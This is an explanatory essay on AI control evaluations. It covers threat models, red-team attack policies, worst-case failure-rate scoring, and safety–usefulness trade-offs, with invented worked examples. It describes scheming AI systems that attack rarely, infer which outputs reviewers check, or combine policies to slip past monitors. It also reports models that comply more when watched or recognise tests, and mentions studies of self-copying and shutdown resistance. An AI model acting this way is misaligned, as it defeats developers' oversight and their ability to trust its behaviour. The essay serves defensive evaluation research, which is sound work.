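# AI control evaluations as a metric derived from a threat model

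## What a control evaluation measures

AI control means keeping the use of an AI system safe even if the system is trying to cause harm. A control evaluation tests how well a developer has done this. It gives separate scores for the safety and usefulness of a deployment protocol, which is the fixed set of rules, checks and permissions under which people use the system. To score safety, testers play the part of a harmful AI and attack the protocol, and evaluators count how often an unacceptable outcome follows. To score usefulness, evaluators let the system do its ordinary work under the same protocol and measure how much valuable work it produces.

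Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, set out the approach in December 2023. Redwood's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI companies' safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their models are misaligned (pursuing objectives that the developers did not intend) and deliberately try to defeat those measures. It also argues that companies could meet this standard for the early generations of very useful AI without any fundamental research breakthrough, but doesn't claim this for later generations. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute among the groups working on control.

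### Control and alignment

Control researchers study what an AI system could get away with if its aims were bad, without assuming that they are, while alignment researchers want the system to have the right aims.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) states that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned system in check. The paper cautions that how strong these measures must be depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable one. Redwood's restriction to early systems is consistent with this caution, since the case for relying on control seems best when the system is not far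 more capable than the people and tools checking it.

The word "control" also has wider uses, which can mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses it for monitoring any finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. That covers much routine engineering in which nobody suspects the system of anything. Uuk and colleagues say developers have lost control of a system once they can no longer reliably predict or steer it. The developers of a scheming model, which deliberately works against them while hiding that it does so, may well have lost control in this second sense. Their protocol could still do well in a control evaluation if the model has no way to turn its aims into serious harm.

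### The dishonest clerk

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a clerk could steal from it. It can check the clerk's references and past conduct. It can also test its own procedures, without assuming anything about the clerk's character, by giving hired testers the clerk's desk, permissions and knowledge of the rules and telling them to get money out. If capable testers repeatedly fail, the bank has some reason to think that a real thief at that desk would fail too.

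The bank's procedures, such as a second signature on large transfers and a daily limit, correspond to the deployment protocol. For an AI system, the protocol might require human approval for consequential actions or restrict access to sensitive resources. The staff who write the procedures are the blue team, and the hired testers are the red team. The testers' plan is the attack policy, which in an AI test is the rule that the simulated harmful AI follows. The policy covers a whole series of tasks because an attacker chooses when to attack as well as how. Policy A might attack on every task, while policy B attacks on one task in fifty and does honest work on the rest. A protocol that stops A could miss B. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the Redwood work as evaluating blue-team protocols against red-team attack policies.

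Before testing starts, the bank has to tell its testers whether they are playing a new clerk or a branch manager, whether they know which transactions the auditors sample, and whether a small theft counts or only a ruinous one. In a control evaluation, the threat model is this brief. It states who might cause harm, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Procedures that stop the clerk may not stop the manager, so a reader can learn very little from a safety score without its threat model.

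The comparison also shows why a control evaluation needs a second score, for usefulness. A bank could end theft by freezing every account, and a developer could make an AI system perfectly safe by discarding all its output, but then neither the accounts nor the system would be of any use.

Banks have long records of employee fraud and can roughly estimate how often clerks steal, but nobody has a similar record for scheming AI systems. A control evaluation avoids the need for such an estimate by assuming that the attack happens.

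### The lack of an agreed measure

Such a score is appealing partly because alignment research has little else like it. A researcher who wants to improve a model's mathematics can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contrasts this loop with alignment research, where researchers cannot get the signal they really want, which is whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action. They have to use substitutes such as behavioural tests, red-team results and experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply. The same reservation applies to good results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and concedes that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in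 deployment.

It is unclear what a unit of progress on alignment would be. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* includes a dialogue about two familiar faults, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and sycophancy towards users. When asked whether alignment research consists of fixing these, one speaker answers that they are more like test cases. A fix for reward hacking that did not reduce sycophancy would be useful, but the speaker cannot say whether it would be "real" progress on alignment.

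*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for sufficiently complex objectives. To measure how far a system's objective is from the true one, somebody must first write down the true one. Anyone who could measure the gap reliably could also use the measurement to build a better objective, so benchmarking alignment becomes circular. This seems too strong as a claim about measurement in general. People can often recognise a clear failure without a formula for success, as a bank can recognise theft without a complete theory of good banking, and control evaluations depend on this. But the paper also observes that every metric reflects a decision about which errors matter and to whom, and this includes control evaluations, since somebody still has to decide which outcomes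 are unacceptable.

Without a common measure, informed people reach very different estimates of how much of the alignment problem is solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think the work is most of the way done. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, written by someone who has also grown more optimistic in recent years, gives a guess of 10% to 20% done.

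Methods for the narrower task of measuring loss-of-control risk are only slightly better developed. In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra objects that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. That would be a case of proxy drift, in which a score loses its connection to what it stood for as people optimise it. She also finds the companies' claims about risk too imprecise to verify or disprove.

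The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It also reports that researchers have begun to measure some components of the risk, such as a model's ability to copy itself or its resistance to shutdown, under stated conditions. It says these results do not show that current systems are capable of a full loss of control.

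Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of such evidence. Three of them independently rated 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The criteria included construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). No study achieved high external validity, and the raters could not check any study against a trusted standard because none exists for these properties. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so their findings about what models can do are well out of date. The measurement problems seem less dated, judging by what Cotra and the Singapore contributors wrote a year later.

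Researchers cannot yet measure whether a model is aligned, so they use control evaluations to answer a narrower question that they can test.

### Three kinds of test

Evaluators can test what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, or what happens under a given protocol if it attacks. People often use results from one kind of test to support arguments that need results from another.

Capability tests address the first question. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The condition matters because evaluators observe only performance, and a poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model underperformed on purpose. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore warns that the worst behaviour testers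 find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Propensity tests measure how a system tends to behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a propensity relative to deployment conditions. This makes propensities harder to measure than capabilities, because results become outdated as those conditions change. Still, researchers can measure some propensities well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents benchmarks for four, including risk aversion and introversion, and finds that among systems of similar capability, differences in propensity predict differences in task performance.

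A model has little reason to hide those traits, but it has more reason to hide a willingness to deceive its developers. At a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI held in July 2026, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented models that complied more when they believed someone was watching, and the difference grew with the stated chance of being watched. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the day, calls this her sharpest result. The Singapore document cites a commercial case in which the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment.

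In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum that draws on Apollo's experience, Pistillo and Stix (2025) write that they know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model's tendency to behave as intended. Evaluators can only look for bad signs, and finding none does not prove that none exist. Pistillo and Stix therefore describe control measures as a second parachute, for cases where tests for scheming have missed a misaligned model, and recommend control evaluations to find out whether those measures work.

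A control evaluation is the third kind of test, and it measures whether a system's deployment permits the harm in question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task provides little evidence of when it will attempt the task or whether its deployment permits the harm. Control therefore needs a separate test, because a model may be able and willing to do damage and still lack the opportunity.

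Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts when told to carry out a certain harmful task, but never attempts the harm unprompted over 1,000 ordinary tasks. When a red team has it attack, an unacceptable outcome follows in 12 of 100 runs under protocol 1 and in 3 of 100 under the stricter protocol 2. Switching protocols doesn't change the model's underlying ability, but it cuts the danger from an attack by three quarters. If it later emerges that the model behaved well on the ordinary tasks because it recognised the test, any safety argument based on that behaviour fails. The rate of 3 in 100 still holds because its calculation didn't assume good behaviour.

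Because of this independence, the result does not show whether the model would attack. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes this limitation in a metric for which testers prompt AI systems to subvert oversight. According to the paper, the metric does not capture whether the systems would try this without the prompt, and the prompting may bring out behaviour that normal use never would. The paper therefore lists misalignment evaluations as a separate metric.

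A safety score is therefore conditional on the model attempting an attack, so an estimate of total risk must also include the chance of an attempt. Pistillo and Stix suggest that developers should eventually have to argue both that a model is unlikely to be misaligned and that it is unlikely to cause harm if it is. If the chance of an attack were 10% and the chance of harm given an attack were 3% (both figures are invented), the chance of harm by that route would be 0.3%. A small enough value for either factor would make the product small, but requiring both arguments protects against a mistake in one of them. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an attack with confidence. A cautious developer can assume it is 100% and plan for a 3% chance of harm, provided that the real model would attack no better than the red team did.

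## How a threat model becomes a score

Besides assuming that an attack happens, evaluators decide in the threat model what the attacker is trying to do, what it knows, and whether it has studied the protocol. They make these choices before running any test, and each one changes the score they report.

### From a decision to a threshold

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn a worry about an AI system into a test of it. They start with the decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. Next they choose a threat model, by which they mean a broad kind of threat, and narrow it to a risk scenario by specifying details such as the targets and the time frame. They use the scenario to derive a critical capability, something a model could do that would make a critical difference to an attacker. Finally, they set a threshold,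 the level at which that capability becomes dangerous.

In the worked example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares about the next year, one jurisdiction, and developers who already work at the sites. These limits save the evaluators a lot of work, because they don't need a nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, and insiders don't need a model's help to learn about the target from outside. The evaluators choose to test for the ability to spread through an internal network while still running malicious code. They set the threshold at a system whose code does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

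Google DeepMind follows a similar order for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where threat modelling identifies capability thresholds and evaluators then test whether a model is approaching them. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start with the level of risk a developer will accept, then use a model of how harm could occur to estimate the capability at which risk would exceed that level without added safety measures.

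A control evaluation also needs a decision, a threat model and a scenario, but it scores outcomes under attack instead of a capability. In the infrastructure example, the attacker is a person using the AI system as a tool, and evaluators want to know how much the tool helps the attacker. In a control evaluation, the attacker is the AI system itself, working under the developer's protocol. Redwood Research's *AI Control* describes the measured quantity as a model's capability to subvert control techniques. This is a capability in a sense, but it depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

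In practice, evaluators have less to estimate with a control evaluation because the safety measures are already in place. After a capability test, someone still has to judge how much harm would get past those measures. The difference is partly one of degree, since Gekker and colleagues suggest testing the malicious code against the security products that the infrastructure actually uses.

A developer who runs a control evaluation still needs a threshold for what failure rate is low enough for deployment. Gekker and colleagues advise experts to agree on thresholds while designing the test, since a dispute does more damage once the results are in. They also point out that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. One reason is that attackers differ in how many attempts they get. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker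 who can make 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI system that loses its access after one failed attempt has only a 5% chance.

### What each part of the threat model fixes

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning along the same lines. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The same seems true of a claim that a protocol is safe.

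The attacker's goal determines which event evaluators count. Suppose a company has an AI system maintain its records, in runs of 100 tasks, and worries about permanent loss of data. Evaluators would count a run as a failure if any record is permanently lost by the end. They would ignore careless work and any deletion that staff reverse from a backup. If the company worried instead about slow corruption of its data, they might count the runs that end with more than 50 wrong records. The same runs could score well under one definition and badly under the other.

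A real scheming model might have a goal that isn't in the threat model. This matters less if the model's behaviour falls within the set of policies considered, because the red team aims directly at the event. A model that causes the event while pursuing another goal should not cause it more often than the most effective policy does. But the score does not cover harms other than the event.

The attacker's knowledge and permitted actions determine the set of attack policies, written A. A policy chooses each action based only on what the attacker has seen so far. Suppose reviewers check 90 of every 100 outputs and catch every attack they check (the figures are invented). An attacker that makes one attempt against this protocol succeeds 10% of the time if it doesn't know which outputs they will check, and every time if it does.

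Evaluators therefore need a reason to treat anything as secret. Carlini and colleagues would generally let a defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by probing the system. A fresh random choice of which outputs to check seems to meet this standard, but a fixed list does not if a model could infer it from which of its past outputs drew comments.

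A threat model also needs to limit the attacker's actions. Carlini and colleagues observe that an unconstrained attacker could alter the values stored inside a neural network, which the defences they study do not address. A control evaluation should keep these limits separate from the protocol's rules. If the protocol blocks access to a database, policies that try to reach the database belong in A, and the red team should test the block. If the threat model instead assumes that the attacker cannot reach the database, the red team won't try, and a faulty block will go unnoticed. A developer could therefore improve the score by adding such an assumption, without making the system safer.

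The side that moves second can adapt to the other. Suppose a reviewer can watch only one of two channels, and an attack succeeds whenever it goes through the unwatched one. Whichever side chooses its channel second, knowing the other side's choice, always wins. In control evaluations, the blue team fixes the protocol first, and the red team then studies it and chooses its attack. Carlini and colleagues insist on the same order, and consider a test against attacks that ignore the details of the defence to be "of very limited utility". If the blue team changes the protocol in response to a result, the old score no longer applies, and the red team needs another turn.

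*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a red team can revise a failed attack and try again, whereas a deployed AI system that fails will probably get caught. The red team can also use knowledge and permissions that the system does not have. These assumptions are conservative because they help make the simulated attacker at least as strong as the real one.

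### The formula

With the event, the set of policies and the order of play in place, evaluators can define the failure rate of a protocol:

F(P) = max over a in A of Pr(unacceptable outcome | P, a)

Here P is the deployment protocol, A is the set of attack policies that the threat model allows, and a is one policy in that set. Pr stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the probability that the unacceptable outcome occurs when the AI system works under protocol P and attacks according to policy a. This probability depends on which tasks arrive, on randomness in the model's outputs, and on any random choices in the protocol, such as which outputs reviewers check. It applies to a run of a stated length, since a longer run gives the attacker more opportunities.

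"Max over a in A" means computing this probability for every policy in the set and keeping the highest. The safety score is 1 − F(P), so if the most damaging policy succeeds in 4% of runs, F(P) is 0.04 and the safety score is 0.96. Usefulness has a separate score.

Enlarging A can lower the safety score but never raise it. The enlarged set still contains the most damaging policy in A, so the maximum over it is at least as high as the maximum over A. If the worst policy in A succeeds 4% of the time, adding one that succeeds 6% of the time raises F(P) to 6%, while adding one that succeeds 2% of the time leaves it at 4%.

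A developer can therefore get a better score just by considering fewer attacks, and scores from different threat models are usually not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, makes this point about attack success rates in general. The exception is when one threat model's set of attack policies contains the other's. For example, a protocol that scores 0.97 against an attacker with full knowledge of it must score at least 0.97 against an attacker with the same permissions and less knowledge. But a score of 0.97 against the less informed attacker doesn't guarantee 0.97 against the fully informed one.

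Evaluators can use the same reasoning to check their red team. If a team with more information finds only weaker attacks than a team with less, it must have missed a stronger attack, since it could have used the other team's. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for attacks on image classifiers. Letting the attacker alter an image more should raise the attack's success rate, and if the rate falls, the attack is probably flawed. A red team can pass such checks without having found the worst policy in A, in which case the measured failure rate will tend to understate F(P).

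### When the average and the worst case disagree

Some security scores use an average instead of the maximum. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for the add-on skills that AI agents use, calculates the percentage of checks a skill passes in each of three groups: abnormal behaviour, permissions and sensitive data. The security score is the unweighted mean of the three percentages. A skill that passes every check in the first two groups but only 40% of those on sensitive data scores 80, just enough for the label "Caution" instead of "Risky". The mean is a reasonable summary of how consistently the skill passes, but an attacker who wants sensitive data would care only about the 40%.

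The choice can reverse the ranking of two protocols. In this invented example, the red team has three attack policies, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which each protocol fails.

| | Protocol P | Protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
| Policy a | 1% | 3% |
| Policy b | 4% | 3% |
| Policy c | 2% | 3% |
| Average | 2.3% | 3% |
| Worst case | 4% | 3% |
| Safety score | 0.96 | 0.97 |

P scores better on average, but Q scores better in the worst case. The average is the right metric if the three kinds of attack occur in equal proportions whatever the developer does. That could be true of accidents, or of attackers who know nothing about the protocol and so cannot adjust to it. In those cases, the developer would have fewer failures with P over many runs.

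If the attacker knows the protocol and can choose its policy, it will choose b against P and succeed 4% of the time. P's low rates for a and c make no difference, because the attacker will not use those policies. Q is the better protocol against such an attacker, which is the kind a control evaluation usually assumes.

Between these cases, an evaluator might think that a scheming model would probably find policy b but could miss it. If a and c are equally likely whenever the model does not use b, P is the better protocol unless the chance of b exceeds 60%. An evaluator who could defend an estimate well below 60% would have a good argument for P, but that is hard to do because there is no record of attacks by scheming models. This seems the best reason to use the worst case even when the attacker might not be perfectly informed.

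This caution has a drawback. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn that thresholds which ignore likelihood can be too restrictive, because other factors may prevent the harm. Carlini and colleagues similarly concede that a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy if an attack is very unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm. A developer who expects only mild harm might reasonably choose P, particularly if P also allows more useful work.

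The worst case is also harder to measure. Carlini and colleagues explain that evaluators can often estimate average performance by averaging results from a few hundred or a few thousand random cases, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures that an attacker could seek out. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

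Even a list of policies with accurate success rates can mislead, because an attacker may be able to combine them. Suppose each run is a single task, and tasks come in two equally common types. Against protocol Q, policy a succeeds on 6% of the first type and never on the second, while policy b does the reverse. Both average 3%. An attacker that can tell the types apart can use a on the first and b on the second, and succeed 6% of the time. This combination is also an attack policy, so it belongs in A. Once the red team includes it, Q has a failure rate of 6%, and P is the better protocol unless a similar combination works against P too.

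Carlini and colleagues address this problem by advising evaluators to take the best attack for each example before averaging. Control evaluators need to adapt this advice because their results are partly random. If they picked the most successful policy for each run after seeing the outcome, they would count the attacker's luck as skill. The attacker should be able to switch policies only based on something it could have observed beforehand, such as the type of task.

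Chance also affects the comparison of P with Q. To distinguish a true failure rate of 3% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level), evaluators would need roughly 5,300 runs for each. With small samples, taking the maximum also introduces bias. If all three policies have a true success rate of 3% and evaluators run each 100 times, the highest of the three observed rates will average about 4.5%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to identify the worst policy and a fresh set to estimate how often it succeeds.

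### Security games in cryptography

Cryptographers have long defined security by what a specified attacker can achieve. They describe a game between a challenger, who operates the encryption scheme, and an adversary, who tries to break it. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) uses a game in which the adversary submits pairs of equal-length messages. The challenger encrypts either every left message or every right message, and the adversary has to work out which.

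An adversary could be correct half the time by guessing, so Bellare and colleagues measure its advantage over a guess. They take the probability that it answers "right" when the challenger encrypts the right-hand messages, and subtract the probability that it answers "right" when the challenger encrypts the left-hand ones. They define the security of the scheme by the maximum advantage of any adversary within stated limits on computing time, the number of requests and the amount of encrypted text. This definition has the same form as F(P). The rules for winning correspond to the unacceptable outcome, and the permitted requests and resource limits correspond to the threat model's restrictions on A.

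In cryptography too, much can depend on giving the adversary one extra permission. *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide to methods for agreeing on a secret key, describes two games. In the first, the adversary can study the public information but cannot interfere. In the second, which is stricter, it can also have the challenger decrypt any messages it chooses except the one it is trying to break. Bellare and colleagues proved limits on what an adversary could achieve against three standard ways of encrypting long messages if it could not request decryptions. They also noted that simple, well-known attacks break all three once it can.

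The main difference from control is how researchers find the maximum. Bellare and colleagues prove upper bounds. For one of their schemes, they show that an adversary's advantage is at most twice what an adversary with comparable resources could achieve against the scheme's basic building block. If the building block is secure, the result covers every adversary within the limits, including those nobody has thought of. A red team finds a lower bound. If it finds a policy that succeeds 4% of the time, F(P) is at least 4%, but some other policy might do better.

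Control evaluators are unlikely to get comparable proofs soon. NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. But a proof about an encryption scheme covers only the mathematics, and Alagic and colleagues warn that a scheme secure in theory can still fail through poor implementation or deployment. A red team attacks a working protocol, so it may find faults of this kind that a proof would miss.

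Without a proof, getting from a threat model to a score takes a good deal of judgement. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes how many assumptions go into each step of a control evaluation, starting with how evaluators choose the tasks that stand in for real work. Seeing this led its author to give up the view that an evaluation could take in a red team, a protocol and some computing power and produce a reliable bound on risk.

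## How safety and usefulness are defined and traded off

Stricter protocols usually reduce usefulness by slowing the work down or ruling some of it out. A safety score doesn't determine how much usefulness a developer should give up for more safety. That depends partly on how safety and usefulness are defined.

### Three pairs of definitions

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris, describes a developer who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. An appendix gives three pairs of definitions of safety and usefulness, each suited to different purposes.

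Under one pair of definitions, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. The developer then weighs the risk from acting against the risk from not acting. It might think it can reduce the risk from other people by staying ahead of them. Shlegeris gives the example of a company that is a year ahead of a competitor and believes it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up.

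Suppose a cautious deployment carries a 1% risk of catastrophe from the developer's own AI and leaves a 6% risk from everyone else, while a bolder deployment carries 3% and leaves 2% (these numbers are invented). If the risks don't overlap, the totals are 7% and 5%, and a developer who only wants to avoid catastrophe should choose the bolder deployment. These definitions are convenient because both scores use the same unit, but the developer can't find out what other people will do by testing a protocol.

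Usefulness can also mean speed, which Shlegeris defines as the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, compared with the rate if it ignored the risk from its own AI. A safety measure might reduce progress as much as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20%. At that speed, an eight-month project takes ten months. To decide whether the added safety is worth the two-month delay, the developer also needs a model of how delay affects risk.

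*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which greater safety means slower development and fewer services for customers. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. If full-speed development would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts that risk to 51% in the baseline case. A 25% risk falls to 14%. These results depend on how much safety research helps, and a control evaluation provides no evidence about that.

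Control researchers at Redwood have used the remaining pair. Safety is the expected utility of the deployment if the model is scheming, and usefulness is the expected utility if it is not. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) If p is the probability that the model is scheming, the whole deployment is worth

p × (expected utility if scheming) + (1 − p) × (expected utility if not scheming)

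These definitions suit a control evaluation because evaluators can study the two cases separately, without knowing p.

### Reducing safety to a probability

Redwood makes a further approximation by measuring safety as the probability of catastrophe given that the model is scheming. A control evaluation estimates this probability with the failure rate under the worst attack policy.

The expected utility of deploying a scheming model is W − C × F, where W is the value of the work it does despite scheming, C is the harm from a catastrophe and F is the probability of one. The approximation drops W because Shlegeris assumes that the risk of catastrophe dominates the value of deploying a scheming model. Since C is the same for every protocol, the protocol with the lowest F then has the highest expected utility under scheming.

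Suppose all the work is worth 1 unit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If F is 10%, the expected loss is 10 units, so it matters little whether the model also does the work. If F is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.1 units, and the work could easily be worth more. The approximation therefore gets worse as protocols get safer.

It also ignores damage short of a catastrophe. A scheming model that quietly does bad research might never cause the event that evaluators count, but it would make W low or even negative. A developer who is mainly worried about bad research needs a different definition of failure.

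### The frontier

Removing every check gives a perfect usefulness score, just as blocking everything gives a perfect safety score. Most protocols fall between these extremes. Here are five invented protocols, with usefulness measured as a fraction of what an honest model would produce without restrictions.

| Protocol | Failure rate under attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0% | 0 |
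| Strict | 2% | 0.90 |
| Clumsy | 10% | 0.85 |
| Light | 10% | 0.98 |
| No checks | 60% | 1.00 |

The clumsy protocol is less safe and less useful than the strict one, so a developer can reject it without having a view on scheming. The other four form the safety–usefulness frontier, because switching between any two of them raises one score and lowers the other.

Along the frontier, each further reduction in failure takes away more usefulness per point. Moving from no checks to the light protocol lowers the failure rate by 50 percentage points and usefulness by 0.02. Moving from light to strict lowers the failure rate by another 8 points and usefulness by 0.08. Blocking everything removes the last 2 points but lowers usefulness by 0.90, which is 45 times as much per point as the move from light to strict. A developer who saw only the safety scores would not know how much usefulness the last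 step gives up.

A protocol can be a poor choice even if no single other protocol beats it on both safety and usefulness. Suppose a new protocol fails 7% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.93. It is safer than the light protocol and more useful than the strict one. But if the developer tossed a coin before each run to choose between strict and light, the failure rate would be at most 6% and the average usefulness would be 0.94, both better than the new protocol's.

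Shlegeris uses the frontier to separate two ways of making a deployment safer. Researchers can push the frontier out by inventing measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. For example, a better check might cut the strict protocol's failure rate to 1% without reducing usefulness further. Or somebody can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness for safety, for instance by moving from the light protocol to the strict one. At the extreme, this might mean not training or deploying a model at all.

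UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists designing protocols with the best balance of usefulness and safety among the areas that need more research, but *the changing north star of ai control* raises the concern that the frontier is becoming a proxy. A published frontier also includes only the protocols somebody thought to test, and it can shift when a red team finds a better attack.

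### Choosing between the strict and light protocols

To choose a point on the frontier, a developer needs to know how likely scheming is and how bad a catastrophe would be. Let 1 unit be the value of unrestricted work from an honest model, and suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units. Treat one run as the whole deployment, so that F is the chance of a catastrophe at any point in it if the model is scheming. With Redwood's approximation, the value of a protocol is

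Value = (1 − p)U − 100pF

where U is usefulness. For the two protocols this gives:

Strict: 0.90(1 − p) − 2p = 0.90 − 2.90p

Light: 0.98(1 − p) − 10p = 0.98 − 10.98p

The light and strict protocols tie when 0.08 = 8.08p, so p = 1/101, or about 1%. The light protocol is better below that value, and the strict one is better above it.

| Probability of scheming | Value of strict | Value of light |
|---|---|---|
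| 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1/101 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| 25% | 0.18 | −1.77 |
| 40% | −0.26 | −3.41 |

The two protocols tie at such a low probability of scheming because they differ by 0.08 in both usefulness and failure rate, while the harm of a catastrophe is 100 times the value of the work. The light protocol is so the better choice only if the odds against scheming are longer than 100 to 1.

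The evaluation measures F and U but not p, so the developer has to estimate p to choose between the protocols. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a hypothetical developer who starts from the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 25% and lowers it to 10% after seeing some evidence. The developer would choose the strict protocol at either figure. In this example, a rough estimate is good enough unless it is close to 1%, so people who disagree widely about how likely scheming is could still agree on the protocol.

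They would also have to agree roughly on the size of the loss from a catastrophe. If it were 1,000 units, the tie would fall to about 0.1%, and if it were 10, the tie would rise to about 9%. An evaluator who combined the two scores into one number would be making this choice for the developer, probably without saying so.

Even the better protocol may be worse than blocking everything, which has a value of zero. The developer should prefer blocking everything to the light protocol when p is above about 9%, and to the strict protocol when p is above 31%. When p is between those values, a developer that can't run the strict protocol shouldn't deploy the model.

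Errors in the failure rates affect these thresholds differently. In its original case for control, Redwood Research guessed that if a control evaluation measured the risk from a scheming model as below 1%, the true risk would be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might have gone wrong. Suppose both invented protocols really fail 10 percentage points more often than measured. The tie stays at 1/101 because the gap between them is unchanged, but the strict protocol is now worth using only when p is below 7%, instead of 31%. So if the errors are similar for both protocols, a developer can be more confident when comparing them than when deciding whether to deploy.

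### What the usefulness score leaves out

The usefulness score assumes the model is not attacking, so it poorly predicts how much work the developer will get if the model is scheming.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* recommends counting a caught attack as a win for the protocol, since the developer then has strong evidence of misalignment and can withdraw the model or prepare for similar attempts. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* acknowledges that the original scoring method implied that developers would be perfectly content to withdraw a model once they were confident it was scheming. Neither the safety score nor the usefulness score accounts for what the developer loses by withdrawing the model.

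A developer that catches an AI scheming could lose a lot of useful work if it responds cautiously. Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, asked whether a decent baseline was to stop using an AI after catching it. Greenblatt agreed, and hoped that the developer would also tell the world, which would then decide carefully when to resume building powerful AIs. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* gives a more detailed minimum policy. The developer would disclose the discovery and halt virtually all use of every model at least as capable as the one it caught. Even if it thought it had fixed the problem, it would redeploy one of these models only if independent experts judged this the best way for the company to reduce risk. The post expresses doubt that companies would be this responsible, but a developer that followed the policy could lose months of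 work from several models, on top of the cost of retraining.

The worked example can include the delay and retraining that follow a caught attack. Suppose a scheming model always attacks, the developer catches every attack that fails, and each catch reduces value by 5 units. The strict protocol, which catches 98% of attacks, is then worth 0.90 − 7.80p. The light protocol catches 90% and is worth 0.98 − 15.48p. They tie at p = 1/96, almost the same as before, but the strict protocol is worth using only when p is below about 12%, down from 31%. Leaving out delay and retraining hardly affects the choice of protocol here, but it makes deployment look much more attractive than it should.

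Counting the loss from catching a scheming model can also affect the choice of protocol, if protocols achieve safety in different ways. A second strict protocol with the same scores might stop 98% of attacks by removing the opportunity, so that the model keeps working and the developer catches nothing. At p = 10%, this protocol avoids an expected loss of 0.49 units, over half of what an honest model's work under the strict protocol is worth. But its developer never finds out that the model is scheming, and may give the next version more freedom. It would be unfair to count the whole loss from a catch against the protocol, because much of it comes from having trained a scheming model in the first place.

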